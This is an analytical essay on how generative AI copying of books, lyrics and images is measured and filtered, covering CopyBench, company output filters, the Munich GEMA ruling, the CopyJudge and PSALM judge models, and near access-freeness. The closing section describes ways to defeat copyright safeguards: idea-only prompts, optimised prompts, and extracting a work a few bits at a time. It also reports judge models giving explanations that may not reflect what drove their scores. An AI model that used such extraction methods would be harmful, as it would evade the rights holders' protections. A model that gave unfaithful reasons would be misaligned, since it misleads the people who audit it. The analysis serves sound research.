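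MemFree filters a model's output during generation, picking a different token whenever the next one would complete a sequence found in the protected text. This removed nearly all the literal copying but left the copying of plots and characters almost unchanged. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that the problem was solved and that GPT-4 Turbo was safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4 Turbo copied events more than twice as often.

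Training the large Llama model to follow instructions reduced all three kinds of copying. However, its score on factual questions about the books fell from 40.0 to 30.2, so it may have copied less partly because it recalled less. In another model, Mixtral, event copying rose from 1.3 to 2.0 percent after similar training.

The figures for events are less reliable than those for wording. Human readers who checked a sample of stories confirmed only 68 percent of the events that the automatic checker had reported. The event descriptions also averaged fewer than ten words, about as detailed as the outline of *The Cold Lighthouse*, so a court might treat many of them as ideas. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing legal conclusions from their results, and a story that shares six events with a novel may well be lawful. But wherever the legal threshold lies, MemFree's blocking of repeated sequences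 would hardly have reduced the number of stories that infringed, if any did.

The count of recited passages that OpenAI gave the court in 2026 is more recent but narrower, since it leaves out plots and characters.

### Rules that companies use

GitHub Copilot's 150-character filter, introduced in 2022, is still available. But according to GitHub's *Find matching code*, some Copilot products can't block matches and show references to the public code instead. For suggestions that appear as a programmer types, Copilot looks for references only when the programmer accepts one, and GitHub doesn't check suggestions the programmer has altered. Showing a reference avoids a false refusal but leaves the legal question to the programmer.

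OpenAI's output filter checks only for passages that the model is prone to reproduce, so its *R* is much smaller than an index of all the model's training data. *R* would omit any passage that OpenAI has not identified as a risk.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, requires its chatbot Claude to refuse to recite lyrics, poetry or passages of published prose, even in part. These published instructions use no overlap score. Claude may offer to describe or analyse the work instead. Once it has refused, it must also refuse narrower requests for the same material later in the conversation. These details apply to the September version, and Anthropic released a newer model with its own prompt in November.

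Claude may reproduce lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but it must rely on its own knowledge of the date and decline if unsure. The cut-off is simple but doesn't match the law exactly. American copyright in works published in 1929 and 1930 had expired before Anthropic published the rule, so refusing a poem from those years is a false refusal in the United States. In Germany, copyright lasts seventy years after the author's death. T. S. Eliot published *The Waste Land* in 1922 and died in 1965, so the rule permits Claude to recite a poem that German law protects until the end of 2035.

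The same prompt forbids Claude to draw any known character, even in a new pose or style. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic from the description, declines to draw him, and makes a banner with a skateboarding axolotl instead. This rule avoids the weakness of image distance because it depends on who the character is rather than how closely the picture matches an earlier one. It also blocks some lawful pictures, since a drawing of a known character may be fair use.

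The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that both passages were new in Fable 5.1. He doubts the timing was a coincidence, since news had broken only days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over song lyrics. He tried the hedgehog request and got almost the same reply as in the example, but that shows only that Claude can follow an example it has just read. In CopyBench, an instruction not to copy had little effect on most of the models tested. Newer models follow instructions much better, but a developer still needs to measure how often they follow this one.

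Anthropic also lists an "ip_reminder" among the notices it may send Claude when a classifier (an automatic detector) fires or another condition is met. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* reports a separate limit that required the earlier Fable 5 to keep quotations from each source under fifteen words. Anthropic publishes only part of its instructions, as Willison points out, so it is unclear whether the limit still applies. Applying it requires no database, because Claude only has to count the words it takes from a page in front of it.

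In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a judge approved an agreement in January 2025 that requires Anthropic to maintain its existing safeguards for the music publishers' lyrics and apply similar ones to new models. The publishers can report failures, which Anthropic must investigate. The agreement does not set a permitted number of matching words. It leaves the technical test to Anthropic and relies on the publishers to notice when the test fails.

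### Song lyrics in Munich

Overlap scores should work well on song lyrics, because people usually ask for the exact words. One test is a German case in which GEMA, a society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

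GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics or chorus of a named song were, without letting it search the web. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. The judges compared ChatGPT's answers with the originals and concluded that the texts were too long and complex to match by chance. They also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had provoked the outputs, because the questions supplied none of the words. They therefore held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the copies.

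The court decided whether the answers infringed by asking whether original elements of the songs were recognisable in them. It took this test from an adviser's opinion in *Mio*, which the European Court of Justice decided a month later. ChatGPT had repeated so much of five songs that the judges had no doubt. For the other four, it had mixed exact lines with invented ones. The judges held that the invented lines made no difference because the real ones were still recognisable.

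The shortest passage was fifteen words from the first verse of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The judges considered it original because it repeats its opening word and contrasts outward strength with inner fragility. Another passage was the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad", which has paired rhymes and reverses a common saying about life being hard.

Word matching would find both passages, since ChatGPT repeated them exactly, but a filter would refuse them only if its threshold were low enough. With spaces, the verse has about 107 characters and the chorus about 131, so both would get past a filter set at Copilot's 150. They could also pass the CopyBench test. If ChatGPT followed the verse's fifteen real words with thirty-five invented ones that matched nothing, the ROUGE-L score against a fifty-word stretch of the song would be 0.30. The same calculation for the chorus gives 0.50. Both are well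 below the test's threshold of 0.8, because ROUGE-L counts the invented lines, which the court disregarded, along with the copied ones.

A limit of fifteen consecutive words would catch both passages, but it would also catch fifteen words of a sweepstakes rule like Morrissey's, which anyone may copy. The Munich judges examined the rhythm, rhyme and meaning of each passage rather than counting words, and a different fifteen words might have had no protection. Anthropic's total ban on modern lyrics would have blocked all nine requests without a word limit, but it would also block a critic who wanted to quote one line.

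The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in its models and in their outputs. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, says the appeal was still open at the end of July 2026.

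In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, MLex expects the appeal to focus on whether a model that has memorised a text contains a copy of it. The Munich court treated the outputs as a separate infringement, so OpenAI could win that argument and still be liable for what ChatGPT displayed.

On July 31, the same court ruled largely for GEMA in a second case, against the AI music company Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". As *KI-Urteil* notes, that ruling is not final either. A filter for a music generator would have to compare melodies and recordings as well as lyrics, and word matching can only compare the lyrics.

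## AI judges that imitate the court's steps

Word and pixel scores don't distinguish the parts of a work that copyright protects from the parts it doesn't. A judge model, an AI model that scores another model's output, can at least follow an instruction to ignore the unprotected parts. Researchers have also given judge models a sequence of steps modelled on a court's. Two such systems are CopyJudge, which compares pictures, and PSALM, which compares stories.

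### CopyJudge's procedure

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the three steps of the *Altai* test to pictures. The system receives a generated picture and the protected picture it may have copied, and assumes that the image generator had access to the protected picture. Every step uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that can interpret images as well as text.

1. One model describes both pictures in words, including their composition, themes, colours and textures (abstraction).
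2. A second model removes whatever it thinks copyright leaves free, such as generic concepts, common patterns and public-domain material (filtration).
3. Three models each give the pair a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence level and a reason. Each then reads the others' answers and may change its own. The debate ends when the three scores are close enough together, or after five rounds.
4. Another model reads the results of the debate and gives a final score.
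5. The system reports infringement if the final score is above a threshold.

Suppose the pictures are Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis and Von D's tattoo. The first model might list Davis's face, the "Shh!" gesture, the arrangement of the fingers, the lighting and the black background. The second should remove the face and perhaps the gesture. If the three judges then score the pair at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the third might raise its score after reading that the other two relied on the arrangement of the fingers.

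However, the three judges see the original pictures as well as the filtered descriptions, so they can still see Davis's face. The Eleventh Circuit worried that jurors may find it hard to ignore unprotected copying that they can plainly see, and the same could be true of models. The judges also see sample pairs that human raters scored for overall similarity, which is a different standard from the one that filtration is supposed to serve.

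### How often CopyJudge was right

Liu and colleagues ran two tests. The first used 4,000 pairs of pictures from D-Rep, a collection in which people had rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as infringement. For the second test, they had three image generators imitate ten cartoon characters and ten famous artworks. For each character or artwork, they picked two pictures from each generator, one that they considered infringing and one that they did not, for a total of 120 pictures.

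The results use two measures. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the labels. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged pairs that really carry the label "infringing", with recall (*Q*), the share of infringing pairs that the system flags:

F1 = 2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*).

The researchers compared CopyJudge with pixel distance, LPIPS, and three other measures. SSCD is a neural network trained to recognise altered copies of a picture, RLCP combines similarity of meaning with similarity of appearance, and PDF-Emb is a detector trained on 36,000 pairs from D-Rep itself. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1, in percent.

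| Method | D-Rep | Characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 27.4 / 42.3 | 51.7 / 67.4 | 50.0 / 66.7 |
| LPIPS | 26.9 / 42.3 | 56.7 / 68.3 | 66.7 / 67.7 |
| SSCD | 43.7 / 44.4 | 58.3 / 70.6 | 90.0 / 90.3 |
| RLCP | 27.0 / 42.2 | 50.0 / 66.7 | 50.0 / 66.7 |
| PDF-Emb | 79.9 / 57.1 | 61.7 / 71.6 | 81.7 / 80.7 |
| CopyJudge | 75.7 / 51.0 | 91.7 / 90.9 | 93.3 / 92.9 |

Three of the older measures appear to do much worse than a coin toss on D-Rep because Liu and colleagues set each method's threshold to maximize F1. If a score is nearly useless, flagging every pair gives the highest F1. Recall is then 1, and accuracy and precision both equal *p*, the share of pairs labelled infringing, so F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). With *p* at 26.8 percent, F1 is 42.3 percent, almost exactly what the three measures scored.

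About 27 percent of the D-Rep pairs must therefore be labeled "infringing". A judge that always answered "not infringing" would be right about 73 percent of the time, only slightly less often than CopyJudge, at 75.7 percent. That judge would catch no infringement, so CopyJudge is more useful than the small difference in accuracy suggests. But CopyJudge's accuracy and F1 imply that it missed about 560 of roughly 1,070 infringing pairs and flagged about 410 pairs labeled "not infringing".

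CopyJudge did much better on the characters and artworks. Judging by its scores there, it caught 51 of the 60 infringing pictures and never flagged a lawful one. It beat older methods by a large margin on the characters but a small one on the artworks, where SSCD got two fewer pictures right. Liu and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of pictures to choose the thresholds, so the scores for every method may be somewhat too high.

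They also tested which parts of CopyJudge helped, using 200 D-Rep pairs and five runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked directly | 73.70 | 42.44 |
| With debate | 75.00 | 43.48 |
| With abstraction and filtration | 76.50 | 44.79 |
| With human-scored examples | 76.50 | 48.35 |
| With abstraction, filtration and debate | 77.50 | 47.62 |
| With everything | 78.50 | 51.70 |

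Every addition helped a little, although some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The court's steps alone raised F1 by 2.4 points, and the examples raised it by 5.9. Much of the improvement therefore came from showing the model how people had rated other pairs, which would help it predict almost any kind of rating.

### Wrong labels

Some of the CopyJudge answers recorded as mistakes may be legally correct. In one case, human raters gave a pair of portraits the maximum score of 5, while CopyJudge gave it 2. Its output described the portraits as showing the same person but differing in pose, clothing, lighting and style. Copyright doesn't protect a person's face, so if that description is accurate, the lower score is probably the better answer, but the test counts it as a missed infringement.

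The artworks have a worse problem, which is that at least eight of the ten are too old to be under copyright, including the *Mona Lisa*, Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* and Raphael's *The School of Athens*. At least 24 of the 30 "infringing" pictures are therefore lawful. If the filtration step had removed public-domain material, as its instructions require, CopyJudge could have scored at most 60 percent on this part of the test. Its score of 93.3 percent shows that it can recognise an imitation of a famous painting.

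*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) used harder lookalikes and found the opposite kind of error. It tested seven models on 1,000 pictures of Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Super Mario. Many were lookalikes that the researchers made by describing a character to an image generator while telling it to avoid that character. The models caught nearly all the pictures labelled infringing but also flagged many of the lookalikes, and their precision ranged from 0.37 to 0.82.

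When asked directly, Claude 3.5 had a recall of 1 for all five characters. Its precision was 0.51 for Batman and 0.64 for Mario, which matched the share of pictures labelled infringing in each set, so it did no better than if it had flagged every picture. Showing it labelled examples first raised its precision for Mario to 0.75. All seven models are now well out of date, and current ones may be better at distinguishing Mario from similar characters.

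### PSALM's ten evaluators

PSALM applies a similar approach to fiction. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, by Noah Scharrenberg and Chang Sun of Maastricht University, presents it as a test based on European Union law. Each of PSALM's ten evaluators is a set of instructions for a judge model, in this case OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano. Six evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scene sequence and world-building. The other four look for parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements, any of which might make the similarity lawful.

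Each evaluator divides its subject into five or six questions. The plot questions cover the chain of events, structure, conflicts, turning points, handling of time and how the story's threads come together. For each question, the judge model compares the two texts and picks one of five labels, from clearly different to nearly identical. It then chooses an overall label based on its answers and a list of weights, and PSALM converts that label to a score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

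Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights themselves, drawing on legal and literary scholarship. In the narrative-voice evaluator, point of view and the narrator's distance from the characters together count for about 45 percent. They acknowledge that other scholars might choose different weights, and that courts don't always add factors up. A text that never evokes an earlier work can't be a parody of it, however funny it is, but it could still earn some points for its jokes under a weighted score.

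PSALM also does not give a verdict. Suppose it compared *The Cold Lighthouse* with *Hot Seat* and gave 0.8 for plot, 0.5 for scenes, 0.3 for characters and 0 for style, voice and world-building. The average would be 0.27 and the highest score 0.8. A developer who needed a single number for a refusal target would have to choose between them, and would face the same difficulty as in averaging over Hand's levels of abstraction.

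Scharrenberg and Sun tested the evaluators on 50 pairs of short passages written for the purpose, five for each evaluator, with one pair for each possible score. They ran every pair five times and report that about 95 percent of the results agreed with the intended score. But they counted any result within 0.2 of the intended score as agreement, so a result could be one score off and still count, such as 0.8 instead of 1 or 0.3 instead of 0.5. The judge model gave exactly the intended score in 211 of 250 runs, or 84 percent.

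Nearly all the larger errors involved pairs with a target score of 0.8. PSALM is therefore least reliable for texts that are very similar but not near-identical, the kind also likely to cause a legal dispute. Scharrenberg and Sun say that their test shows how consistently PSALM applies its own criteria, and that only a comparison with expert judgments could show whether those criteria match the law.

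### Copied style or copied text

They then used PSALM to study what Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, takes from books during fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised collection. The collection had about 500 prompts based on Dutch literature from before 1900, translated into modern Dutch and English. Each prompt asked for a scene in the style of a particular work or author, and the answer was the real passage from the book.

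After fine-tuning, the researchers tried to make the model forget roughly 130 of the passages. They used negative preference optimisation, a form of training that makes selected answers less likely. The table gives average scores for those passages. The word overlap score combines exact matches with two measures of shared wording, and the content score covers character, plot, scenes and world-building.

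| | Original model (English / Dutch) | Fine-tuned (English / Dutch) | After unlearning (both languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Style and voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Content | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |

Scharrenberg and Sun's figures for the fine-tuned models don't support their conclusion that fine-tuning caused stylistic copying "well beyond verbatim memorisation". Even in Dutch, where exact copying was slightly less common, 90 percent of the answers contained the source passage word for word. A word-for-word copy has the same style, characters and plot as the original, so PSALM should give it scores near 1. The paper's appendix describes the models as "near-perfect retrievers of the training passages". A simple word filter would have caught almost all of these outputs.

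The original model may also not be a fair comparison. According to one part of the paper, it received general scenarios while the fine-tuned model received the questions it was trained on. According to another, both models received the same prompts. If the prompts differed, that difference could explain some of the increase.

The unlearning results are a better test because the exact copies had disappeared. Style and content scores remained above those of the original model, slightly in English and more clearly in Dutch. This is some evidence that a model's output can still resemble a work after the model stops reproducing it exactly. But word overlap also remained higher than before fine-tuning, and a score of 0.3 means only limited similarity on PSALM's scale. A few outputs still scored as very similar or nearly identical in character or world-building, and a lawyer could learn more from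 reading those than from the averages.

The paper also offers a statistical test to show that the unlearned models had not returned to their original state. The test appears to use the wrong figures, because it gives the original English model a plot score of 0.98, which is the fine-tuned model's score elsewhere in the paper.

A more convincing experiment would use only outputs that share few words with the source. It would compare each output with a passage by the author whose work the model had learned, and with a passage by another author of the same period. If PSALM consistently scored the first comparison higher, it would be detecting similarity that word counts miss. The CopyBench results for MemFree suggest that such similarity exists.

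### PSALM's reading of European law

PSALM's writing-style evaluator prompts the judge model to compare features such as vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, and to ignore what the texts are about. Individually, these are techniques that anyone may use. Two unrelated novels by the same writer could score close to 1 for style, and so could a lawful new story in that writer's style. A developer who refused outputs with high style scores would block that story.

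PSALM is designed around the American term "substantial similarity", and the paper doesn't cite *Mio and konektra*, which set out the European test. Much of its treatment of plot, character and stock elements relies on American decisions, including *Nichols* and the South Bronx case, *Walker v. Time Life Films*. European judges might treat a stock character in much the same way, reasoning that an author who follows a convention makes no creative choice. But Scharrenberg and Sun also use *Nichols* to justify giving the sequence of events more weight than other parts of a plot, and an American opinion from 1930 is weak evidence that a European court would do the same.

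When the fine-tuned models began to recite their training passages, the quotation evaluator's score for lawful quotation rose from near zero to between a third and a half of the maximum. Lawful quotation normally requires a legitimate purpose, such as criticism, and an acknowledgement of the source, but a model that simply recites a passage provides neither. Scharrenberg and Sun note that PSALM leaves out some of the legal conditions. A developer who subtracted the defence scores from the similarity scores would therefore lower the score for the most blatant copying.

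### What would count as the right answer

None of these studies uses legal findings as labels, and *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* acknowledges this about its own. D-Rep's labels record how similar people thought two pictures were, and the labels for CopyJudge's 120 pictures are the researchers' own opinions. For the most ambiguous superhero pictures, ten people voted on whether each one resembled the character, and the majority vote became the label. PSALM's labels are the scores that its test passages were written to receive.

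*Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (Hwang and Hwang, 2024) proposes altering the melody, rhythm and chords of five short piano tracks by different amounts, asking listeners which versions sound plagiarised, and designing a judge model to predict their answers. The answers would show which changes listeners notice, but not what copyright protects, since listeners may hear plagiarism in a chord progression that any songwriter can use.

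Court decisions are the obvious alternative, though they cover only a small and unusual share of disputes. American courts issued well over a thousand opinions on substantial similarity between 1978 and 2020, which is enough for a serious test. But someone caught copying a whole book will probably settle, and an author with a hopeless claim may never sue.

Suppose that out of 100 disputes, 45 are obvious copying, 45 are obviously lawful and 10 are close. Suppose also that only the close ones reach a verdict. A judge model that got every obvious dispute and six of the close ones right would be right in 96 percent of all disputes but only 60 percent of those that reached a verdict. A model trained on the verdicts would also see no examples of the obvious disputes, which make up most of its work.

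A verdict can also depend on something other than similarity. In two American music cases, *Selle v. Gibb* and *Repp v. Webber*, the melodies were very similar, but the defendants won because they were unlikely to have known the earlier songs. A model trained on these two verdicts alone might learn to treat closely matching melodies as lawful. To avoid this, a researcher would need to record the court's finding on similarity separately from who won. She would also need cases decided after the judge model was trained, since the model might otherwise repeat a famous verdict from its training data.

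Researchers could also show the same pair of works to many copyright lawyers or mock jurors and record every answer. If seven out of ten found infringement, the label would be 0.7, and a good judge model would output a probability close to that. Scharrenberg and Sun consider validation by copyright lawyers, literary scholars and judges the most urgent next step for PSALM. Labels from lawyers or mock jurors would still be predictions of what a court would do, but they could cover the easy disputes that never reach court.

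### Comparisons with courts and juries

No published study appears to test language-model judges against decided copyright cases. The closest is *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023), which used human listeners and older similarity algorithms. The cases dated from 1915 to 2018 and came from seven jurisdictions. Courts had found infringement in 18 of the 40, so always answering "no infringement" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

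Yuan and colleagues asked 51 people to judge the disputed passages as full recordings, bare melodies or printed lyrics. People who heard the recordings matched the courts in up to 83 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the best algorithm. People who saw only the lyrics did no better than chance. The researchers had expected the bare melodies to work best, because courts have traditionally treated melody as the most important part of a song. One possible explanation is that the sound of the recordings influenced the courts too.

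Earlier algorithms had seemed more accurate. One matched 18 verdicts out of 20 and another 16 out of 20, but the researchers had chosen only disputes about melody. Even the newer and more varied collection leaves out cases that depended on whether the shared material was protected, such as those in which both songs resembled older public-domain works. It therefore hardly tests filtration, the step that CopyJudge and PSALM were supposed to add.

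Yuan and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Lund, in which listeners judged the same two melodies differently when the tempo or instruments changed. A judge model's answer might likewise depend on whether it received a recording or a score. In the dispute over "Blurred Lines", the 2013 hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, the parties argued over whether the jury should consider the recording or the score.

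Studies outside copyright have compared language models with real judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) uses language models to repeat an experiment in which human judges decided a war-crimes appeal based on a real case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and how strongly precedent supported one side. The models decided much as the human judges had, except that they were not influenced by the legally irrelevant sympathy that had influenced the humans.

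Simulated jurors were less detached in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which had language models play jurors with different backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. The jurors' first impressions were hard to change, and their decisions often followed ideology or affinity with the defendant. The instructions to act as particular people may explain much of the difference from Posner's results. A developer would try to remove these biases to apply the law evenly, but might keep some to predict what a jury would do.

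### Reasons, consistency and scale

An AI judge can explain its answer, which Sedlik's jury did not have to do. CopyJudge lists the elements of each picture that it treats as original and gives a reason for its score, so a photographer could point out that the list wrongly omitted the lighting. Anyone can also inspect PSALM's weights and, if they disagree with them, change them and rerun the comparison.

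But the stated reason may not be what produced the score. CopyJudge gave 4 out of 5 to two pictures of colourful streets that human raters had scored at 1. Its explanation was that the scene was probably common, which made infringement less likely, but that is a reason for a low score. In the superhero study, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for a "plausible reason" why a picture it had wrongly flagged might be a violation. Its answers cited features such as a moustache or a cape, but it could have given them whether or not those features affected its original decision.

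AI judges could also be more consistent than juries. A developer can give every pair of works to the same model with the same instructions, and can leave out the irrelevant facts that affected lay people in the experiment by Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan. Posner's results suggest that a model may disregard some of those facts even when it is given them. However, PSALM gave different scores across five runs to one pair of characters meant to score 0.8, even though Scharrenberg and Sun had set the judge model's randomness to zero. The reported average and spread imply that the pair scored 0.8 three times, 0.5 once and 0.3 once. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would have refused the same text in three runs and allowed it in two. Running the judge several times and averaging the scores would reduce this variation, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

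The largest advantage is speed. The lawsuit over the *Crave* novels took four years to reach a decision on similarity, while CopyJudge took an average of 88.7 seconds per pair, most of it for the debate. That is fast enough to audit a sample of outputs, or to score a generator's pictures while training it to avoid infringement. It is slow for someone waiting for a picture, and checking that picture against 1,000 works one after another would take about 25 hours. Faster models and parallel processing would shorten the wait, but the developer would still pay for every comparison.

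CopyJudge and PSALM both assume that the right reference work is already known. *AMCR* makes the same assumption for its similarity score, on the grounds that a copyright owner who complains already knows which work she thinks someone copied. A filter on new outputs has no complaining owner to identify the work. Scharrenberg and Sun suggest a fast search that picks a few likely sources from a large library for the slower judge to compare. The search would probably use embeddings or measures of writing style, so the judge would never check the output against a copied work that those methods missed. PSALM also compares passages of only a few hundred words, so it could miss a novel that copies another's plot over three hundred pages without any two passages looking alike.

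## Guarantees based on access to the original work

The two poets in *Feist* could each hold a copyright in the same poem because neither had read the other's. Some computer scientists have built a copyright safeguard on the same principle. They limit how much any one protected work can affect what a model produces, without defining substantial similarity. The model should then be hardly more likely to imitate a book that was in its training data than one that was not. A developer who could guarantee this would not have to quantify similarity or work out which of a million books to compare an output with.

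### Near access-freeness

The best-known version comes from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, who call it near access-freeness (NAF). For each protected work *c*, they imagine a "safe" model trained without any access to *c*. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the real model answers prompt *x* with output *y*, and let *safe*(*y* | *x*) be the same probability for the safe model. The real model is *k*-NAF if, for every protected work, every prompt and every output,

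log₂ [ *p*(*y* | *x*) / *safe*(*y* | *x*) ] ≤ *k*.

The limit *k* is measured in bits. At *k* = 0, the real model is no more likely than the safe model to produce any given output, and each extra bit doubles the maximum ratio of the real model's probability to the safe model's.

Now let SubSim(*c*) be the set of all outputs that are substantially similar to *c*. The definition implies that *p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* · *safe*(*y* | *x*) for each output *y*. Adding this up over every *y* in SubSim(*c*) gives

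*p*(SubSim(*c*) | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* · *safe*(SubSim(*c*) | *x*).

Suppose a parent asks for a picture book about a lighthouse keeper, and a model trained without *The Cold Lighthouse* has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing something substantially similar to it. With *k* = 10, the real model's chance is at most 1,024 times higher, or about one in a million. With *k* = 30, the multiplier is more than a billion, so the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

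The derivation works for any set of outputs, so the inequality holds for both a New York judge's version of SubSim(*c*) and a California jury's, even if they disagree about whether *Hot Seat* belongs in it. A broader notion of similarity raises the right-hand side, because the safe model is then more likely to produce a match by accident.

A safe model can also copy a book if the user pastes the text into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, so the real model can do the same without violating the definition. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable, since people don't blame a word processor for what users paste into it.

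### Combining two models

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues use only two. They split the training data in half, assuming that each protected work appears in only one item, and train a model on each half. Whichever half contains a work, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. If the two models are *q*₁ and *q*₂, the combined model gives each output the lower of their two probabilities, divided by a total *Z*(*x*) that makes the results add up to 1:

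*p*(*y* | *x*) = min{*q*₁(*y* | *x*), *q*₂(*y* | *x*)} / *Z*(*x*).

Suppose each model has memorised one book and recites it half the time when someone asks for a story about the sea.

| Output | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | Lower | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of *The Cold Lighthouse* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The text of another protected book | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A new story about a storm | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
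| A new story about a shipwreck | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The lower probabilities add up to 0.4, so *Z* is 0.4, and the combined model never outputs either book. In a real model, the zeros would be very small probabilities. If *q*₂ had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing *The Cold Lighthouse* by accident, the combined model's chance would be 2.5 in a billion.

That factor of 2.5 is 1/*Z*, and no output can exceed it, because the lower probability is never greater than either model's own. *Z* measures how much the two models overlap. It equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between their probabilities. The guarantee is therefore

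*k* ≤ −log₂(1 − TV(*q*₁, *q*₂)),

or about 1.3 bits in the example. If the two models had no outputs in common, *Z* would be zero and no model could satisfy the definition.

Finding the lower probability for every possible text or picture is rarely practical. Vyas and colleagues therefore offer a second method, CP-*k*, which draws an output from a model trained on all the data and calculates the log ratio against each of *q*₁ and *q*₂. If either ratio exceeds a threshold, it discards the output and draws again. This is a refusal target with the log ratio as *s* and the threshold as *τ*, except that two models replace the reference works.

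Vyas and colleagues tested CP-*k* on a standard collection of tiny pictures, to which they added many copies of two pictures standing in for protected works. A model trained on all of these pictures often reproduced the two. With a threshold of 500 bits, CP-*k* discarded 3.5 percent of the outputs, and none of 2,000 released pictures was a copy. They estimate that a safe model would produce one of the two pictures exactly with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the bound remains tiny even after this probability is multiplied by 2⁵⁰⁰. The estimate covers only exact copies, and a safe model would be much more likely to produce a picture that was merely similar.

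The text experiment used two trained models with 350 million weights each. The bound on *k* averaged 0.23 bits per token, while the uncertainty about the next token averaged 3.2 bits. If those averages held for every token, the chance of reproducing a given passage of 100 tokens would be about 2⁻³⁰⁰. But they are least likely to hold when a prompt leads into a book that one model has memorised, because that model is then almost certain of the next word and the other is not.

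The method by He and colleagues, which blends a strong model with a safe one trained on openly licensed text, also satisfies a form of NAF. Across six pairs of models, it removed up to 75 percent of the difference in copying between the strong model and the safe one. However, its main guarantee limits the average log ratio instead of the maximum. Suppose a model recites a protected book in 1 percent of its answers, and the safe model would do so with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Those answers add only about 5 bits to the average, so a 5-bit limit on the average would allow them, whereas a 5-bit limit on the maximum would make recitation practically impossible. He and colleagues also prove a version that limits the maximum. Their tests measured shared wording, so they don't show whether the method reduces the copying of plots.

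### Prompts that defeat the guarantee

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025, revised 2026) proves that models can satisfy NAF and still output protected works word for word.

One of his proofs uses a prompt that contains only a work's ideas. Suppose the training program stores every work in a table, under a description of its ideas. When a prompt matches a description, the model returns the stored work, and otherwise it behaves normally. *The Cold Lighthouse* is in the first half of the data. A user asks for a story about a keeper who burns his furniture to save a fleet, and *q*₁ returns the book with probability 1. The other model, *q*₂, might write the same text by accident with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. Since *q*₁ gives every other output a probability of zero, only the book has a nonzero minimum across the two models. Dividing by *Z* raises that minimum to 1, so the combined model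 returns the book every time.

The theorem about the two-model construction is still true, but for this prompt *Z* is 10⁻⁶⁰ and *k* is about 199 bits, which cancels out the tiny probability that *q*₂ would generate the book.

No sensible developer would add such a table, but a model that has memorised a work may respond to a description of it in much the same way. Cohen discusses an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi prompted an image generator with captions a few words long. With a picture's original caption, the chance of getting an infringing copy was 0.40 percent on one attempt and 13.64 percent after repeated attempts. With prompts optimised for the attack, the figures were 8.52 and 77.36 percent. The experiment used a version of CP-*k* changed to release a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so Cohen treats the results as strong but not conclusive evidence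 against CP-*k*.

A developer could block the attack through ideas by requiring the same small *k* for every prompt. But NAF limits each answer separately, and a user can send many prompts. For example, suppose a safe model answers every prompt with eight random bits, so each possible answer has a probability of 1 in 256. Another model could answer the prompt "1" with the first eight bits of its training data, "2" with the next eight, and so on. Each answer is 256 times as likely as it would be from the safe model, which *k* = 8 allows. Since eight bits can encode a letter, a user could obtain all of *The Cold Lighthouse* one letter at a time.

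A smaller *k* only slows this down. With *k* = 0.1, the model can still output a bit that is correct about 53.6 percent of the time. If the user requests the same bit 10,000 times, the majority answer will almost certainly be right.

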